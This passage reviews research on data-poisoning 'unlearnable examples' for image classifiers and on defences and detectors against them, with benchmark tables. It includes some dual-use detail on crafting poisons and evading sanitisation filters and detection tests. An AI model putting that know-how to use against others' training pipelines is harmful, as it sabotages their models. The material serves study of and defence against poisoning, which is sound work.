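Projection fails against AR for the opposite reason. In a simplified version of AR's noise, two neighbouring pixels always have equal noise in one class, $(c,\,c)$, and opposite noise in the other, $(c,\,-c)$, with $c$ randomly positive or negative. The noise on each pixel averages zero in both classes, so a linear classifier cannot use it. A small filter that subtracts one pixel from the other can separate the classes, because it outputs zero only for the first. AR's noise follows a longer rule of the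 same kind. The linear classifier therefore learns the ordinary content of the photographs, and projection removes some of that content and leaves the noise.

The case of TAP is less obvious, since a linear classifier fits all of its perturbations when trained on them alone. But the trainer has only the poisoned images, and a linear classifier fits just 62.40% of those, not far above the 53.94% for clean images, because the photographs mask the perturbations. NTGA doesn't follow this pattern. A linear classifier fits only 31.48% of its poisoned images, yet projection restores accuracy to 82.21%. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues call this surprising and don't explain it.

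The method also does more damage as the number of classes grows, because it removes one direction per class. On clean CIFAR-100, it lowered accuracy from 74.14% to 26.78%. When the dataset was poisoned with class-wise EM, accuracy was higher, at 41.83%, presumably because more of the removed directions belonged to the poison.

Subtracting each class's average image, a seemingly simpler way to remove a class-wise pattern, left accuracy at 13.05% on LSP and 12.62% on OPS. The average contains the class's typical content as well as the poison, so subtracting it adds a new pattern to every image in the class, which works as another shortcut.

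### What poisoned networks learn anyway

Sandoval-Segura and colleagues also asked whether networks trained on poisoned data learn anything useful. They saved each network after every pass through the data, froze all but the last layer, and trained a new last layer on 5,000 clean images. If the frozen layers had learned only the shortcut, accuracy should have been no better than with an untrained network, which reached 35.97%.

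The best saved network reached 69.99% for TAP, 58.73% for AR, 57.12% for NTGA, 47.70% for OPS and 43.31% for LSP. It reached 39.56% for EM, which is little better than the untrained network, and 34.09% for class-wise EM, which is slightly worse than the untrained network. With TAP, the features kept improving throughout training, which makes sense because its perturbations are real features with the wrong labels. With AR, the network learned useful features in the first few passes through the data and then lost them.

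This is not a practical defence, because Fowl and colleagues found that training from scratch on 5,000 clean images gives higher accuracy. The result matters more to data owners, because low test accuracy does not prove that a network has learned nothing from their photographs.

### CUDA: a poison that filters the image

Most poisons add a small perturbation to each image. Sadasivan, Soltanolkotabi and Feizi (2023) introduced CUDA, which instead blurs the images, using a different filter for each class. On CIFAR-10 the filter is a 3 × 3 grid of weights. The poisoner sets one random weight to 1 and the other eight to random values between 0 and 0.3, then slides the grid over every image in the class and rescales the result. This needs no surrogate model and takes about 11 seconds, compared with 22.6 hours for REM.

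A row of pixels that goes from black to white might have the values 0, 0, 255, 255, 255. If the filter for one class adds 0.3 times the left-hand neighbour to each pixel, the row becomes 0, 0, 196, 255, 255 after rescaling. If the filter for another class adds 0.3 times the right-hand neighbour, the row becomes 0, 59, 255, 255, 255. Each filter softens a different side of the edge. Both change one pixel by 59 steps, far more than the usual limit of eight, and the position of that pixel depends on the photograph. *Learning from Convolution-based Unlearnable Datasets* (2024) found that CUDA's changes were at least 3.8 times as large in the L2 norm as those of the other poisons it measured.

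The damage comes from the link between filter and class, rather than from the blur. Using the same filter for all images left accuracy at 90.47%, while using a different filter for each class reduced it to 18.48%. The poisoned network classified 99.91% of test images correctly when Sadasivan and colleagues blurred them with their own class's filter, but only 2.53% when each class received another class's filter.

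Adversarial training is a poor defence against CUDA, and a larger radius makes it worse. Accuracy was 44.40% at a radius of 4/255, 32.85% at 8/255 and 19.32% at 16/255. REM showed the opposite trend, because a larger radius eventually covered its changes. CUDA's changes remain outside even the largest radius, and increasing it probably only removes more of the content that the network could have used instead of the shortcut.

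### COIN: scrambling the filter

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting and Corrupting Convolution-based Unlearnable Examples*, built a random transformation against CUDA, called COIN. It replaces each pixel with a blend of pixels from a randomly chosen spot nearby. Along a single row, the trainer draws a random shift $s$ between −2 and 2 for each pixel and splits it into a whole number $m$ (rounded down) and a remainder $n$. The new value at position $i$ is

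$$x'_i=(1-n)\,x_{i+m}+n\,x_{i+m+1}$$

A shift of 0.3 blends 70% of the pixel itself with 30% of its right-hand neighbour. A shift of −1.6 blends 60% of the pixel two places to the left with 40% of the pixel one place to the left. In a real image, the trainer draws a horizontal and a vertical shift and blends four pixels.

In effect, COIN adds a separate random filter at each pixel on top of the class's filter. The combined filter varies within a class, and the classes resemble one another more, so the filter no longer identifies the class. In the black-to-white row, COIN blurs and shifts the edge at random, which makes it hard to tell which side CUDA had softened.

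Sadasivan and colleagues had already tried blurring CUDA's images with random 3 × 3 filters, but accuracy stayed below 14%, probably because they applied one filter across the whole image. The random filter and the class's filter then combine into a single filter that is still the same everywhere in the image, whereas COIN's filter varies from pixel to pixel.

Li and colleagues compared COIN with other defences on CUDA's version of CIFAR-10, using ResNet-18:

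| Defence | Clean test accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 26.49% |
| Grayscale | 25.77% |
| Orthogonal projection | 29.77% |
| AVATAR | 30.67% |
| ECLIPSE | 32.87% |
| UEraser | 39.85% |
| JPEG | 45.10% |
| Adversarial training | 50.59% |
| COIN | 71.90% |

COIN is clearly the best of these, though its accuracy is still more than 20 points below that of a network trained on clean data. It did about as well on two variants of CUDA that Li and colleagues designed themselves, which use filters that blur only horizontally or only vertically.

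COIN's advantage over adversarial training nearly vanished on larger images. On a hundred-class subset of ImageNet, COIN averaged 37.48% accuracy over four networks, and adversarial training averaged 36.60%. CUDA uses 9 × 9 filters on these images, but COIN still shifts pixels by at most two places, which may be too little to disrupt the effect of a filter that size. Li and colleagues found that larger shifts eventually damage CIFAR-10 images, but the ImageNet images have seven times as many pixels along each side and might tolerate them better.

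COIN also restored accuracy to 80.1% on OPS and 81.1% on class-wise random patches. Li and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't work on every poison, and they apply it only to images they have first identified as filtered.

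## Can poisoned images be detected before training?

All the defences described so far reduce accuracy somewhat if the data is clean, so a trainer would like to know whether the data is poisoned before choosing one. A trainer who could also identify the individual poisoned images could discard them, or repair them and leave the rest unchanged.

### Filtering out inserted points

Early work on poisoning assumed a different attack, in which the poisoner could not alter existing training examples but could insert a few new ones with any label, for instance by opening a user account and submitting fake reviews. The usual defence is data sanitisation, which means removing unusual-looking examples before training.

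Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, studied two such filters for data with two classes, aiming to limit the harm from any possible attack, known or unknown. The sphere filter removes points that are too far from the average of their class. The slab filter measures that distance only along the line between the two class averages.

Suppose there are $n$ clean points, the poisoner adds $\epsilon n$ more, and $\mathcal{F}$ is the set of points that pass the filter. For any parameters $\theta$, define

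$$U(\theta)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{\text{clean}}\mathcal{L}\big(f(x;\theta),y\big)+\epsilon\max_{(x,y)\in\mathcal{F}}\mathcal{L}\big(f(x;\theta),y\big)$$

The first term is the average loss on the clean points. The second is the loss the poisoned points would add if each were the worst point the filter allows. The trainer chooses the parameters with the lowest total loss on the mixture, so that total cannot exceed the minimum of $U$. Since losses are never negative, the loss on the clean points cannot exceed that minimum either.

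This certificate assumes that the loss on clean training data is close to the loss on test data, and that the filter removes few important clean points. The trainer must also find the true minimum, which is possible for a support vector machine (a type of linear classifier) but not for a deep network.

Steinhardt and colleagues first gave the filter the true class averages, which a real trainer would not know. They tested it on handwritten ones and sevens and on photographs of dogs and fish. Even with 30% extra points, all poisoned, no attack they tried raised the error above 4%, and the certified limits were 7% and 10%. The filter did much worse on IMDB reviews, described by counts of 89,527 different words. Adding 3% poisoned points raised the error from 12% to 23%, apparently because so many words are irrelevant that a poisoner has many ways to make harmful points that pass the filter.

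A real trainer has to calculate the averages from the poisoned data, so the poisoner can move the filter. Suppose 100 clean points average 10, and the filter accepts anything within 5 of the average. A poisoner who adds 30 points at 16.5 raises the average to 11.5, and all 30 points barely pass. With averages calculated this way, the error on ones and sevens reached 40% when the poisoner added 30% poisoned data, but the data was still safe at 5% or less.

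Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, then designed attacks against five filters. Besides the sphere and the slab, these included filters that flagged points with a high loss, points far from their nearest neighbours, and points that did not fit the main directions of variation in the data. Each filter removed the most unusual 5% of each class and stopped every existing attack the researchers tried.

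The new attacks by Koh and colleagues placed the poisoned points close together, so that each had near neighbours and the group pulled the fitted model towards itself. A small group cannot move the class averages much, so against the sphere and slab filters the poisoner searched for the most harmful points that the filters would accept. They also proved that clustering does not weaken an attack on a support vector machine, because two distinct points, one per class, can do as much damage as any larger set. Adding 3% poisoned data raised the error from 3% to 24% on spam detection and from 12% to 29% on IMDB. These attacks assumed that the poisoner knew the clean data, the test set and the training procedure.

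### Why these filters miss altered photographs

Sanitisation relies on a clean majority to define what is normal. If the poisoner alters every image, the filter bases that definition on poisoned images. The certificate also fails, because its first term requires clean examples in the training set.

Altered images are not outliers even when most of the data is clean. The spread of pixel values implies that a CIFAR-10 image typically lies about 13 units from its class average in the L2 norm. The usual budget of 8/255 allows a change of at most 1.74. A change of that size at right angles to the line joining the image and the average increases the distance only from 13 to about 13.1.

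*Witches' Brew* (2020) shows that an outlier filter can do little better than removing images at random, although the poison tested was a targeted one with twice the usual budget. Of the 500 CIFAR-10 images the filter removed, 248 were poisoned, compared with an expected 200 from random removal. Removing the images with the highest loss should work even less well against a poison such as EM, which makes images easier to fit, because the images removed would mostly be clean.

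Methods built to find backdoors don't transfer well either. In *Unlearnable Examples Detection via Iterative Filtering*, Yu, Zheng and colleagues (2024) tested two of them on partly poisoned CIFAR-10. Deep k-NN, which compares an image's internal features with those of its neighbours, correctly sorted 56.1% of images into clean and poisoned on average. TeCo, which checks how consistently predictions withstand different kinds of image corruption, was correct for 50.4%. The paper suggests that TeCo fails because a backdoor trigger switches the prediction to another class, while an unlearnable example needs no such switch.

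### Testing a whole dataset

Newer detectors look for the shortcut, which makes poisoned images unusually easy to fit. In *Detection and Defense of Unlearnable Examples*, Zhu, Yu and Gao trained networks with a learning rate so low that training on clean CIFAR-10 did not converge. Networks trained the same way on poisoned images still reached 100% training accuracy.

In their main test, the trainer fits a linear model or a two-layer network to the suspect dataset and treats training accuracy above 70% as evidence of poison. The two-layer version is useful because random cropping and flipping can stop a linear model from fitting the poison. A three-layer network would fit clean images too well.

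A theorem supports the test for one kind of poison, in which each class has its own random pattern that moves every value up or down by $\epsilon$. For $N$ images with $d$ values each and $C$ classes, a linear classifier can separate the poisoned images perfectly with probability at least

$$1-NC\left(2e^{-d\epsilon^2/18}+e^{-d/32}\right)$$

The classifier can use the patterns as its weights. When it multiplies an image by the pattern of the image's own class, the poison contributes $\epsilon^2$ for each of the $d$ values. The photograph's contributions are randomly positive or negative, so they largely cancel.

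For CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, the expression is far below zero, so it guarantees nothing. A guarantee would require images with more than about 250,000 values each, and CIFAR-10 images have 3,072. More convincing evidence comes from an experiment in which Zhu, Yu and Gao built this classifier for CIFAR-10 and it correctly classified 49,963 of the 50,000 poisoned images. For poisons that vary from image to image, the evidence is entirely experimental.

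They also propose a test with a ResNet-18. The trainer sets some images aside and shifts every pixel value in the others up or down by half the full range. The network trains on the shifted images, and the trainer measures its accuracy on the unshifted ones. Such a large shift ruins much of what a network learns from clean photographs, but most shortcuts survive it. The threshold is again 70%.

The table gives results for CIFAR-10 with every image poisoned. The error-maximising poison is the same adversarial type as TAP, and CP targets networks that learn from unlabelled images.

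| Training data | Linear | Two-layer | Shift down | Shift up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 46.53% | 57.33% | 49.08% | 42.12% |
| EM | 99.99% | 99.77% | 97.85% | 100.0% |
| REM | 78.49% | 99.41% | 99.10% | 99.40% |
| NTGA | 97.39% | 99.13% | 90.82% | 95.26% |
| Error-maximising | 80.48% | 98.52% | 99.96% | 99.20% |
| AR | 46.96% | 96.75% | 90.96% | 99.98% |
| OPS | 99.94% | 99.78% | 98.66% | 85.13% |
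| CP | 47.49% | 56.87% | 81.31% | 78.28% |
| CUDA | 97.89% | 80.40% | 13.62% | 25.08% |

The linear model misses AR and CP, the two-layer network misses only CP, and the shift test misses only CUDA. Running both the two-layer network and the shift test would therefore catch every poison in the table. Anyone who knew that clean images give 49.08% would also find CUDA's 13.62% odd.

The threshold depends on how hard the clean data is to classify. Koh and colleagues report that a linear classifier misclassifies only 0.7% of clean handwritten ones and sevens, so the linear test would wrongly flag them as poisoned. Zhu, Yu and Gao had no false alarms with a threshold of 70%, but they checked only three clean datasets.

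These tests matter most to a trainer without trustworthy test images, since accuracy on images set aside from the poisoned data gives no warning.

The tests also become less sensitive when only some of the images are poisoned. Zhu, Yu and Gao applied the downward shift to five poisons at different proportions. With 60% of images poisoned, accuracy was between 73% and 79%, so the test detected all five. With 20% poisoned, only EM, at 70.73%, exceeded the threshold.

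### Turning the test into a defence

Strong augmentation prevents the simple-network test from detecting the poison. With random resized crops, flips, colour changes and occasional grayscale, the two-layer network fitted 27.28% of EM-poisoned images and 27.41% of clean ones. Zhu, Yu and Gao reasoned that a change that stops a simple network from fitting the poison might also stop a deep network from relying on it.

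Their defence starts by adversarially training a two-layer network on the poisoned data. The trainer then adds to each image the small noise that most increases this network's loss, and trains a ResNet-18 on the noisy images with strong augmentation. The slow search for this noise runs only on the small network, so the procedure took about 80 minutes on CIFAR-10, compared with 270 for adversarial training. The last column below gives the best result from several versions of adversarial training.

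| Poison | No defence | Noise only | Augmentation only | Both | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EM | 10.09% | 10.72% | 75.62% | 88.01% | 84.00% |
| REM | 25.30% | 25.69% | 79.21% | 79.28% | 81.06% |
| NTGA | 11.23% | 17.96% | 78.48% | 89.00% | 84.19% |
| AR | 17.18% | 14.57% | 75.81% | 80.20% | 85.25% |
| Error-maximising | 7.19% | 28.74% | 56.96% | 61.19% | 84.75% |
| EntF | 83.10% | 48.15% | 90.84% | 88.17% | 73.61% |

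Augmentation provides most of the defence's benefit. The noise adds 10 to 12 points of accuracy on EM and NTGA but almost nothing on REM. The defence is weakest against the error-maximising poison, which is itself adversarial noise. When Zhu, Yu and Gao reversed their noise so that it lowered the small network's loss, accuracy on that poison rose from 61.19% to 74.36%. A trainer would have to know the type of poison to decide whether to reverse the noise.

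### Finding the individual images

A test on the whole dataset can show that a defence is needed, but not which images to remove. Images poisoned with filters like CUDA's can be identified individually, because these filters tend to leave dark pixels along the edges. Li and colleagues add up the red, green and blue values along each edge and use a support vector machine to classify the image from the 12 totals. This detector works only on filtered images, and a poisoner could probably defeat it by cropping off the dark border.

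Yu, Zheng and colleagues aimed for a more general method. They mixed equal numbers of clean and poisoned images, trained a network on half of the mixture, and tested it on the other half. With EM or OPS, accuracy on the unseen poisoned images approached 100% within a few passes, while accuracy on the clean ones rose slowly. So if training stops early, the images the network classifies correctly are more likely to be poisoned.

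Their method, Iterative Filtering, repeats this experiment. For a dataset with $C$ classes:

1. Split the images at random into two halves and train a new network on one half, stopping early.
2. Test the network on the other half. Treat each misclassified image as clean and change its label from $y$ to $y+C$, which turns "dog" into "clean dog".
3. Repeat with new random splits until a round relabels no more than 2% of the dataset.
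4. Once during the process, train a network only on the images that still have their original labels. Test it on the relabelled images, and give back the original label to any it classifies correctly.

The images that still have their original labels at the end are the suspected poison. The extra labels help because a network trained with a "clean dogs" class tends to put other clean dogs in it. This counts as a mistake, so the method relabels them too. A poisoned dog still has the shortcut for "dog", so it is more likely to keep its original label. On EM, the extra labels raised the share of correctly sorted images from 85.3% to 94.3%, averaged over datasets with 40%, 60% and 80% of images poisoned.

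The table gives precision (the share of flagged images that are poisoned) and then recall (the share of poisoned images that are flagged). Yu, Zheng and colleagues instead report false acceptance and false rejection rates. These rates match their reported accuracies only if false acceptance means the share of flagged images that are clean and false rejection means the share of kept images that are poisoned. Their precision and recall in the table are calculated using these definitions.

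| Poison | 20% poisoned | 40% poisoned | 60% poisoned | 80% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EM | 94%, 18% | >99%, 72% | 96%, 97% | 98%, >99% |
| OPS | 95%, 58% | 99%, 83% | 98%, 94% | >99%, 95% |
| LSP | 39%, 7% | 97%, 52% | 96%, 94% | 97%, 98% |
| REM | 27%, 2% | 95%, 58% | 84%, 93% | 91%, 98% |
| AR | 22%, 2% | 57%, <1% | 86%, 2% | 83%, 98% |

Iterative Filtering works well on the first four poisons when they cover most of the dataset, but it misses most of the EM, LSP and REM images when they make up only 20% of it. The published error measure averages the two reported rates, which obscures these misses. For EM at 20%, the measure is only 11.4%, although the method misses more than four-fifths of the poisoned images.

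A low proportion of poison hurt detection less on a 100-class subset of ImageNet. With 20% poisoned, recall was 94% for EM, 79% for OPS and 62% for LSP, and precision was around 75%. The number of classes does not explain the improvement, because CIFAR-100 also has 100 classes and recall for EM there was only 17%.

The method fails against AR at every proportion. It flagged about 95% of all the images at 80%, so its 98% recall there means little. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues found that a network trained on AR learns useful features first and loses them later. Stopping early therefore probably ends training while the network still has those features. When Zhu, Yu and Gao trained ResNet-18 at four learning rates, the highest clean test accuracy at any point in training was 65.70% for AR and 62.03% for the error-maximising poison, but 40.80% for EM. The same problem may affect TAP, which Yu,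 Zheng and colleagues did not test.

### Detection with D-VAE

D-VAE, the purifier that predicts the perturbation in each image, can also detect poisoned images. Yu, Wang and colleagues found that when only part of a dataset is poisoned, D-VAE predicts perturbations for the clean images too, and these can also act as poison. They add the predicted perturbation to every image and train a network on the modified images. The network learns to rely on the perturbations, so it classifies the original poisoned images correctly but does badly on the original clean ones. The trainer then flags every original image that the network classifies correctly.

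Recall was at least 99.9% for EM and LSP at all four proportions of poisoned images, from 20% to 80%. Precision rose with the proportion, from 70.9% to 97.8% for EM and from 47.2% to 96.8% for LSP.

For EM, these figures mean that the method wrongly flagged 9% to 10% of the clean images at every proportion. A network that learned nothing about clean images would produce about the same rate, since it would guess the right label one time in ten. With 100 classes, lucky guesses should be much rarer. Precision is lower when less of the data is poisoned mainly because there are more clean images to flag by mistake. LSP's false-alarm rate was higher, at 28% when 20% of the images were poisoned, so the network in that case must still have learned something from the photographs.

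### What a filter keeps and loses

Suppose a dataset has 50,000 images, of which 10,000 are poisoned and 40,000 are clean. With the error rates above for 20% poison, a trainer who discards every flagged image gets approximately these results:

| Filter and poison | Images flagged | Clean images lost | Clean images kept | Poisoned images kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D-VAE, EM | 14,100 | 4,100 | 35,900 | 0 |
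| D-VAE, LSP | 21,200 | 11,200 | 28,800 | 0 |
| Iterative Filtering, EM | 1,900 | 100 | 39,900 | 8,200 |
| Iterative Filtering, LSP | 1,800 | 1,100 | 38,900 | 9,300 |

D-VAE removes all the poisoned images but also discards many clean ones, more than a quarter of them with LSP. Iterative Filtering discards few clean images but leaves the dataset almost as poisoned as before. With EM, it reduces the share of poisoned images only from 20% to 17%.

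Yu, Zheng and colleagues argue that failing to detect poison at this proportion matters little, because a network can learn from the clean majority of images. That is reasonable if the poison is spread evenly across classes, but not if it is concentrated in one, as when LSP cut accuracy on a single CIFAR-10 class to 2.7%.

### Discard or repair?

Discarding poisoned images works best when plenty of clean ones remain. In *Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimisation* (2025), a network trained on a clean half of CIFAR-10 reached 91.16% accuracy. Adding poisoned images lowered this to 69.68%, while training on the full clean dataset gave 95.12%. A filter that removed every poisoned image would therefore recover most of the lost accuracy, and repairing those images perfectly instead would add only about four more points.

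If every image is poisoned, a perfect filter leaves nothing to train on, so the trainer has to repair the data. Deletion also gives data owners what they wanted if they poisoned their images to prevent training on them. If a face-recognition company detects and deletes someone's protected selfies, its system still learns nothing from them. Detection followed by deletion is therefore mainly useful against sabotage.

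A trainer can combine the two approaches by purifying only the flagged images. Yu, Zheng and colleagues did this with AVATAR's diffusion model on CIFAR-10, and averaged the results over five poisons:

| Share poisoned | No defence | Purify every image | Purify flagged images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 91.78% | 85.64% | 92.17% |
| 80% | 87.47% | 85.91% | 90.61% |

Purifying every image was worse than using no defence, because it also degraded the clean images. Purifying only the flagged images gained 3.1 points over no defence at 80%, but just 0.4 at 60%.

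D-VAE's false alarms matter less if the trainer repairs flagged images instead of removing them, because a wrongly flagged clean image loses some detail but stays in the dataset. Yu, Wang and colleagues combined detection with purification when 20% of the images were poisoned, and accuracy was between 90.55% and 93.50% across seven poisons. JPEG compression of the whole dataset gave about 85%. The two lowest results with D-VAE were for TAP and SEP, the adversarial poisons. Yu, Wang and colleagues report detection rates only for EM and LSP, so it is unclear how many TAP or SEP images their detector finds.

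### Can a poison evade detection?

Koh and colleagues defeated their five filters with attacks designed to evade them. The three papers on detecting unlearnable examples include no comparable test. AR, CP and CUDA each evade at least one of the whole-dataset tests, but they were not designed to.

The closest thing to a test of whether poisons can evade detection was a defence tried by Zhu, Yu and Gao. When they added their adversarial noise to images with the error-maximising poison, two detection tests gave 32.53% and 37.81%, far below the 70% threshold. (Their tables disagree about which two tests these were.) Yet a network trained on those images with ordinary cropping and flipping reached only 28.74% accuracy on clean test images. A dataset can therefore pass simple detection tests and still ruin a classifier. The result also counts against their view that poisons work because simple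 networks can fit them.

The combined changes may exceed the usual budget, so this experiment does not show that a poison within that budget could escape detection. A poisoner could also avoid the shift test by altering fewer images, but this would leave the trainer more clean data. Zhu, Yu and Gao leave the design of unlearnable examples that resist detection to future work.

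## Which defence works against which poison when all are tested alike?

A trainer who detects poison still has to choose a defence, and the results reported so far are hard to compare. Most come from papers that introduced a new defence, and each research group made its own copies of the poisons and trained its networks in its own way. Qin and colleagues built APBench to remove those differences. It tests nine poisons against eight defences and four ordinary augmentation methods in one codebase.

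### The test conditions

In the main test, the poisoner alters all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images and gives each its own perturbation where the method allows it. The surrogate is normally a ResNet-18, as is the trainer's network, so the poisoner avoids the usual problem of not knowing the network's design. Trained on clean data, this network reaches 94.32% accuracy.

Every defence runs at one fixed setting. JPEG compression uses quality 10. Adversarial training uses a radius of 8/255, with ten search steps of 2/255. AVATAR adds noise up to step 60 of 1,000 before denoising, and UEraser-Max trains on the worst of five random augmentations of each image.

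Training length varies more. The main text gives 200 passes through the data for every CIFAR-10 network, but the appendix lists 50 passes with no defence, 200 for JPEG, AVATAR and adversarial training, and 300 for UEraser-Max. The extra passes probably help UEraser-Max a little, as they did on EM in the earlier tests of UEraser.

All the APBench figures in this section come from the August 2023 preprint. Qin and colleagues published the benchmark in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* a year later.

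| Poison | No defence | Grayscale | JPEG | UEraser-Max | AVATAR | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EM | 20.78% | 92.03% | 80.72% | 93.61% | 75.62% | 82.51% |
| REM | 17.47% | 92.27% | 85.44% | 92.43% | 82.42% | 77.46% |
| TAP | 6.27% | 11.01% | 84.08% | 79.05% | 87.75% | 79.92% |
| LSP | 13.06% | 64.70% | 80.14% | 92.83% | 76.90% | 81.38% |
| AR | 11.74% | 35.17% | 84.75% | 90.12% | 88.60% | 81.15% |
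| OPS | 14.69% | 19.88% | 78.48% | 77.99% | 66.16% | 14.95% |

### Where each defence fails

Grayscale has some of the best results in the table and some of the worst. EM and REM seem to depend almost entirely on colour, which grayscale removes, so accuracy on them comes within about two points of clean training. Grayscale preserves TAP's perturbations, which are fine patterns of light and dark, and accuracy stays near chance.

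LSP falls in between, at 64.70%. Its coloured blocks take random values in each channel, and grayscale conversion averages the three channels. If the channels are independent, the usual brightness weights leave about two-thirds of the pattern's strength, so a network can still use it.

Adversarial training fails on OPS, where accuracy is only a quarter of a point higher than with no defence. On the other five poisons, its accuracy stays between 77.46% and 82.51%. This narrow range is consistent with the guarantee, which holds however the poisoner computed the changes. The final accuracy then depends mostly on how much accuracy adversarial training itself sacrifices. Even on REM, which Fu and colleagues designed to resist adversarial training, accuracy is only 2.5 points lower than on TAP. They prepared REM for a radius of 4/255, half the radius used in training here.

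JPEG gives middling results against all six poisons in the table, with an average accuracy of 82.27%, about 12 points below clean training. APBench does not report how the defences affect clean data, but Yu and colleagues, who developed D-VAE, measured clean-data accuracy in their own tests as 85.47% with JPEG, 85.17% with adversarial training, 89.61% with AVATAR and 92.74% with grayscale. Roughly nine of the 12 points lost with JPEG therefore come from damage to the photographs, and only three from poison that survives.

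AVATAR works best against the poisons that grayscale handles worst. It has the best result on TAP and the second-best on AR, whose patterns are fine-grained, and does worse on EM and LSP, whose colours are smoother. It is least effective against OPS, which alters a single pixel.

UEraser-Max exceeds 90% on four poisons but drops to 79.05% on TAP, below both JPEG and AVATAR. TAP's perturbations contain real features of another class. UEraser's augmentations are meant to keep a photograph's subject recognisable, so they probably preserve many of those features too.

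No defence in the table exceeds 78.48% on OPS, almost 16 points short of clean training. Ordinary augmentation does surprisingly well on this poison. CutMix reaches 64.72%, close to AVATAR, presumably because the pasted patch sometimes covers the altered pixel. On the other five poisons, CutOut, CutMix and MixUp never exceed 43.07%.

### Choosing a defence for an unknown poison

A trainer who doesn't know the poison could choose the defence with the highest average accuracy or the one with the best worst case. The average is a reasonable guide if the poisoner has no particular defence in mind, but the worst case matters more if the poisoner can guess the trainer's choice. For example, a poisoner who expects adversarial training can use OPS.

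The table gives the average accuracy and then the lowest. The second column covers the six poisons above, and the third adds DC, HYPO and NTGA. The last column comes from tests by Yu and colleagues, who used the same six poisons plus NTGA and SEP.

| Defence | APBench, six poisons | APBench, nine poisons | D-VAE paper, eight poisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grayscale | 52.51%, 11.01% | 59.37%, 11.01% | 38.29%, <20% |
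| JPEG | 82.27%, 78.48% | 81.23%, 68.72% | 82.64%, 77.33% |
| UEraser | 87.67%, 77.99% | 88.16%, 77.99% | 65.06%, 49.14% |
| AVATAR | 79.58%, 66.16% | 81.30%, 66.16% | 84.67%, 71.62% |
| Adversarial training | 69.56%, 14.95% | 71.71%, 14.95% | 74.68%, 9.48% |
| D-VAE | not tested | not tested | 90.01%, 86.38% |

On APBench's six poisons, UEraser-Max has the best average and JPEG has the best worst case, though only by half a point. On the larger set of nine, UEraser-Max has the better worst case, since it never falls below 77.99% while JPEG falls to 68.72% on NTGA. A worst case depends heavily on which poisons the researchers include, and a tenth poison could lower any of these figures.

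UEraser-Max is therefore the best choice if APBench's results are right. Knowing which poison was used would add little, because a trainer who picked the best defence in the table for each of the six poisons would average 89.20%, only 1.5 points more than one who always used UEraser-Max.

In tests by Yu and colleagues, UEraser averaged only 65.06%, well below JPEG, and fell to 49.14% on AR, where APBench reports 90.12%. In tests by Zhu and colleagues, UEraser exceeded 91% on EM, NTGA and AR but reached only 69.63% on REM, compared with 92.43% in APBench.

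UEraser came first in the benchmark built by its own developers, and D-VAE came first in the paper that introduced it. These results aren't necessarily wrong, but researchers usually know best how to set up their own method, which may give it an advantage.

JPEG is much more predictable than UEraser. Its average was 81.23% over APBench's nine poisons, 82.64% in the tests by Yu and colleagues, and 82.02% in the original tests by Liu, Zhao and Larson. A trainer who can't check the result on trustworthy test images has good reason to prefer JPEG, even though it scores several points lower than UEraser if APBench's figures hold.

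Trainers who do have such images can try several defences and keep the best network. Choosing between grayscale and JPEG in this way would raise the average over the six poisons from 82.27% to 85.29%. Choosing between JPEG and UEraser-Max would give 88.59%.

### Three defences that APBench does not include

APBench leaves out D-VAE, orthogonal projection and the defence from *Detection and Defense of Unlearnable Examples*, which combines strong augmentation with adversarial noise. Cai, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *FUSE*, the paper behind the compression-resistant poison mentioned earlier, list results for all three on four older poisons:

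| Defence | Clean | EM | LSP | AR | OPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D-VAE | 93.29% | 91.42% | 91.20% | 91.77% | 88.95% |
| Strong augmentation and noise | 92.76% | 88.01% | 64.34% | 80.20% | 78.83% |
| Projection | 90.16% | 65.17% | 87.99% | 13.03% | 87.94% |

Cai and colleagues seem to have taken most of the table's numbers from earlier papers rather than from a common test. Every figure for D-VAE and projection matches the original paper to the second decimal place, and so do the EM and AR figures for strong augmentation and noise. Cai and colleagues also describe their EM as class-wise, but Sandoval-Segura and colleagues reported the 65.17% accuracy for projection on *per-image* EM, and 89.98% on class-wise EM. The three rows therefore come from different set-ups, and small differences between them mean little.

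The large differences are still informative. D-VAE is the only one of the three without a weak result. Projection does very badly on AR because it removes only what a linear classifier can learn. When Sandoval-Segura and colleagues trained a linear classifier on each poison's perturbations alone, it fitted only 39.58% of AR's but nearly all of those from the other poisons they tested.

Combining strong augmentation with noise is least effective against LSP, probably because LSP's blocks are large and uniform enough for much of the pattern to survive cropping and a little added noise.

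OPS is the hardest poison in APBench, but D-VAE and projection both restore accuracy to almost 90%. Its difficulty seems to depend on the choice of defences. JPEG, AVATAR and adversarial training treat each image separately, so they don't use the fact that every image in a class has the same altered pixel. Projection and D-VAE look for patterns that the images in a class share, and one pixel in a fixed place is about the simplest such pattern.

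Even a very large difference may not hold in another set-up. Zhu and colleagues also tested projection against AR, with the same dataset and kind of network, but report an accuracy of 84.69% rather than 13.03%. Combining figures from the two papers could make projection look either useless against AR or about as good as JPEG.

### Computing time and other requirements

Qin and colleagues also report how long each defence took. The times below are upper limits for one training run on CIFAR-10 or a dataset of similar size, using a single Nvidia V100 graphics processor. AVATAR took four hours to purify the images, and the table adds one hour for training a network on them, the same as for JPEG.

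| Defence | First network | Each further network | Clean data needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3 hours | 0.3 hours | none |
| Grayscale or JPEG | 1.0 hour | 1.0 hour | none |
| UEraser-Max | 3.2 hours | 3.2 hours | none |
| Adversarial training | 4.7 hours | 4.7 hours | none |
| AVATAR | about 5 hours | about 1 hour | enough to train a diffusion model |

Training on JPEG-compressed images took about as long per pass as training with no defence, while UEraser-Max took about twice as long and adversarial training nearly five times as long. Compression tripled the total training time because its networks trained for 200 passes instead of 50.

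Adversarial training is hard to justify on these figures. It needs almost five times as much computing as JPEG, and it is more accurate on only three of APBench's nine poisons, by less than two points each time. Its main remaining advantage is the guarantee, which covers any poison within the radius, including ones not yet invented. UEraser-Max is easier to justify, because it takes 2.2 hours longer than JPEG and gains 5.4 points on average over the six poisons, if the APBench results hold.

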